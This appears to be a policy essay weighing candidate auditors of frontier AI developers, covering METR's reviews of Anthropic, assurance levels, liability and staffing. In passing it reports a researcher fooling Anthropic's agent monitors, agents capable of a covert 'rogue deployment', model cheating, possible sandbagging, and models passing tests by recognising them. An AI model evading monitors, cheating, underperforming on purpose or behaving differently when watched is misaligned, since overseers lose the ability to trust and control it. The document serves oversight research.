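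Liability does not depend on a regulator's knowledge or a verifier's independence, and a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. But a court can usually award damages only after the harm has happened, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth. Governments can also use both approaches. Constantin notes that the EU's strict product liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026 and will apply alongside the AI Act. The FRONTIER Act would leave developers open to lawsuits under generally applicable state laws, even though it protects their verifiers.

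## Who could credibly audit frontier AI developers

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would require assessments every six months, so credible auditors will be needed. They must have the technical skill to recognise a weak safety test and enough independence to publish a harsh report without losing their income or next assignment. They need access to the models, records and staff required to check a developer's claims, and enough security to protect what they learn. They also need enough people to keep pace with developers that release a new model every few months.

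### Accountancy firms and consultancies

Of the possible auditors, the large accountancy firms are strongest on staffing and security because they employ many auditors and have long handled confidential records. They also know how to check whether a company followed its own procedures, and could probably do much of the work for a compliance audit in Illinois.

It is less clear that the audit firms could judge a test of a frontier model. Helen Brand, who heads the accountants' association ACCA, argues in a 2025 EY paper that AI assessments must be more than checklists. When the firms audited how platforms handled systemic risk under the DSA, they mostly checked procedures.

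Consultancies are entering the field too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture as one of the company's evaluators, alongside METR and SecureBio. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. But a consultancy that earns money installing a developer's models for other clients could meet a narrow reading of that rule and still have a reason to protect the developer's reputation. Accountancy firms that sell advice on AI have the same problem.

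### What METR has done

METR, a donor-funded nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has much more experience with frontier models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concludes that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company.

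A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning.

### A review of one risk report

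METR also reviews the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first such review was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A review from spring 2026 shows in more detail what an outsider can achieve.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other sciences. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of Anthropic's tests of the model's ability to work alone had become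 too easy to be informative.

METR began its review on 6 March. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, details of follow-up conversations with participants, an internal review of the report, and some results of the company's monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. From an earlier review, METR also had answers to more than two dozen questions, as well as five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of another report.

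The most important survey question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that the model fell short. METR considered this scale far too coarse to support a claim of very low risk.

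The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. It began by telling employees that the company would use their answers to help decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level. The table with the main question described capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Five employees initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It disclosed to METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

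METR also disputed the argument's logic. A model might run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of the research. It would not have replaced the researchers, but it could speed up progress enough to create the dangers Anthropic was trying to rule out.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. A reader who saw only the verdict would have missed the main finding that Anthropic had not proved its case.

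METR wrote one review of Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April and another that anticipated small revisions. It expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. In both reviews, METR objected to the survey's design and to the argument. It recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and an answer option for a chance below 1%, but these changes could only improve later surveys.

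Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing. It had also let METR say publicly that the review was under way, which made the veto harder to use because people would have noticed if no review appeared. A veto still weakens an auditor's position, and METR said it wanted to limit future publication checks to redactions. Anthropic kept the veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review of its August report, and again did not use it.

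### More access and more redactions

METR had closer access to the evidence in its next project, which examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

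This access let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal views. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An Illinois auditor looking for misleading statements would have to make the same kind of comparison.

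METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also contains a finding that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Readers could not check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether they mattered to its conclusions.

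That right is valuable, and METR has a method for using it. When it reviewed an earlier report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them, the balance between secrecy and the public interest, and whether the missing information was material. But because most of the evidence is hidden, the public has to rely on METR's judgement, which makes METR's independence more important.

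METR took no payment from Anthropic, so it had no fee to lose, but it needed the company's consent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

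METR's finding on the early-warning threshold, published after this criticism, suggests that these ties do not stop it from contradicting Anthropic. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators when it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but this doesn't give METR a legal right to stay.

Some organisations need developers' goodwill less than others. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a commenter from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, writes that losing official relationships with developers would not threaten the group's existence. An auditor depends more on developers because it has little to audit without their records.

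### How many auditors the work would take

METR's project at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks and covered one question at one company. If five developers each needed six studies of that size every six months, the 60 studies a year would take 1,650 person-weeks, or about 36 people working full-time. A few nonprofits could hire that many people, but they would be competing with developers for them.

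Finding auditors with the right mix of skills may be harder than finding enough auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Chiodo also considers access to people more useful than access to a million documents. Software cannot easily reduce the time auditors spend on interviews.

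In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Its six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Teams of that size at five developers would require 30 people, not counting staff for METR's other work.

### Apollo Research

Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models deceive people or pursue hidden goals. Developers have often brought it in late. For example, it had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and reacts to alarming behaviour.

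Apollo has a stake in this argument because it has taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator, but the incident supports the argument. Apollo also sells a monitoring product called Watcher. If a developer used Watcher to supervise its agents, Apollo could be auditing its own safeguard. An audit law could prevent this by barring auditors from assessing their own products, much as the DSA bars auditors from selling a platform related services.

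### AVERI and the four assurance levels

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is best known for designing audits and has not yet shown that it can carry them out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders verify developers' safety and security claims using secure access to non-public information. Miles Brundage, the corresponding author, works at AVERI, and the many contributors include people from METR, Apollo, universities and insurers.

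Under this proposal, auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. They would choose their own measures. Simply applying the company's measures is a weakness of some platform audits. The auditors' conclusions would expire when the assumptions behind them no longer held, for example after a major update.

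Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The example claims below are about a developer's filters against hacking requests.

| Level | Evidence | What an auditor might claim | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | The filters on the tested version blocked the attacks we tried | Matches the best practice of early 2026 |
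| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Records and interviews also support the claim that the company uses and maintains these filters | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a broader examination of systems and processes | We confirmed most of this independently, but cannot rule out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
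| AAL-4 | Strong enough to detect material deception | The company has not hidden a weaker version or a failed test that would change our conclusion | Not yet feasible |

METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 shows how much an auditor may have to take on trust at the lower levels. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. That confidence could have been misplaced if the answers were false.

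METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 seems closer to AAL-2, at least on the question it studied. METR used internal data and interviews, and examined the company as well as individual models. But Anthropic could decline requests for information, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. The Illinois audit might not even reach AAL-1 on a model's behaviour, because the law doesn't clearly give the auditor a right to test anything.

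The levels could also help readers who might otherwise take any audit as proof of safety. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* sets out eight conditions for effective assessment and warns that a poorly designed system could protect AI companies more than people, overlook the most important causes of risk, or neglect the harms that affect people most.

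The group cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Brundage and colleagues partly address this concern by including social harms, which the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. But they focus on the most capable AI, and a much less capable hiring tool can still treat applicants unfairly.

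### Universities and governments

Universities have many of the people who could improve audit methods. Better methods are needed because assessors still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes. But academics also teach, advance their careers by publishing, and may lack the secure facilities a developer would demand. Some work instead through separate organisations, such as Transluce, an independent nonprofit led by Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley.

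Transluce tested whether frontier models behave differently depending on who appears to be asking, by giving them the same tasks but changing the user's identity. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. Evaluators who use employee accounts might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does, so they should repeat some tests as ordinary customers.

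Government institutes have strong technical teams and don't depend on developers' fees, but the AI Office's safety unit is small and the British institute needs developers' consent to test closed models.

| Candidate | Skill | Independence | Access | Security | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountancy firms | Strong on procedures, unproven on frontier models | May sell the client other services | Depends on the contract or law | Long experience with confidential records | Many auditors, probably few model specialists |
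| METR | Strong on capabilities and control | No fee from Anthropic, but social ties to developers | Deep at Anthropic, but revocable | Uses company equipment there | Six people at Anthropic |
| Apollo Research | Strong on deceptive behaviour | Also offers a monitoring product | Often late, now seeking an embedded role | Would need a developer's trust to go deeper | Specialised and in demand |
| AVERI | Strong on audit design | Depends on its future funding and clients | None guaranteed | Unproven | Unproven for large audits |
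| Universities | Strong on methods | Varies with research funding | Usually limited | Often a poor fit for secret work | Mostly part-time |
| Government institutes | Strong on model testing | No fees, but political pressure | By law in the EU, by consent in Britain and the US | Official safeguards, but a serious accident in Britain | Small for the number of releases |

### Staff who change sides

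People with the right skills often move between developers, nonprofits and governments. One contributor to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined OpenAI. They were policy researchers, but auditors have the same career options.

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI developers and auditors, in either direction. A strict rule that made engineers wait two years before auditing any developer would leave much of their technical knowledge out of date. A narrower rule could bar them only from auditing their former employer and require them to sell their shares in it. For auditors who move to developers, the rule should cover the company they have just audited, because the promise of a job there could influence their findings.

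Chiodo told Krywko that embedded auditors who get a desk and join staff for drinks may find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the team and having colleagues outside the company review the team's conclusions would help, but both would take more staff.

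### Liability for a bad audit

Lawsuits can punish careless auditors, but the threat of being sued affects potential auditors differently. A large accountancy firm can pay substantial damages, so it has reason to be careful, and also to withhold conclusions when the evidence is uncertain. A nonprofit with little money might refuse the work.

Brundage and colleagues propose a more limited safe harbour than the broad immunity the FRONTIER Act would give IVOs. It would protect auditors acting in good faith only if they followed established best practice. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the American board that supervises auditors of company accounts. This oversight body could revoke an auditor's accreditation even if no victim had sued.

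This would leave careless auditors exposed to liability, but a court would first have to know what best practice is. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Until the field agrees on standards, an auditor could do good work and still not know whether the safe harbour applied. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by approving the audit plan in advance, as the FRONTIER Act would require for IVOs, and protecting auditors who carried it out properly.

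### Auditing with AI

AI tools could let a small team examine far more evidence. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not deliberately underperforming. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could also analyse material too sensitive for auditors to read themselves. For example, a tool might search a developer's incident records and report how many failures involved a particular safeguard, without revealing how the safeguard works.

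Auditors who use an AI model to analyse evidence face a conflict between independence and security when they choose the model. Anthropic gave METR free tokens (the units in which companies measure use of their models), and METR mostly used them for data analysis. If the audited company's own model analyses the evidence, it may share a blind spot with the system under audit. A rival's model would avoid that problem, but the auditor would have to send one developer's secrets to another.

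Running a downloadable model on the auditor's own secure computers would avoid both problems. Such models are somewhat less capable than the best closed ones, so auditors would need to check a sample of the results by hand. They should do that with any model, and also plant known failures in the records to measure how many the model misses.

### Who signs when auditors work together

No candidate does well on all five tests, so Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia. An accountancy firm could check a developer's controls while METR or Apollo evaluated the model. A university could help design the evaluations, and a government institute could repeat some of them.

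Suppose the accountancy firm confirms that the developer ran every test in its policy, while the specialist finds that the model passed only because it recognised the tests. If each body signs only its own part, readers still don't know whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. The two bodies can also miss mistakes that neither part covers. For example, the firm might confirm that the safety committee approved one version of a model while the specialist tested a later one.

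One body should therefore sign the overall conclusion and answer for all of it, including its partners' work. For a compliance audit, the accountancy firm is the natural choice, because most of the evidence concerns procedures and the firm could pay damages. But it might tone down a specialist's findings to keep a valuable client. The contract should let the specialist publish its own findings, with redactions only for genuine secrets, and require the firm to explain any disagreement.

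The specialist should lead an adequacy assessment, because an accountancy firm could not competently defend a judgement about how dangerous a model is. The specialist would need insurance and perhaps the firm's help in managing the audit. The FRONTIER Act already points towards this arrangement, because an IVO's licence would depend partly on the work of the experts it hired.
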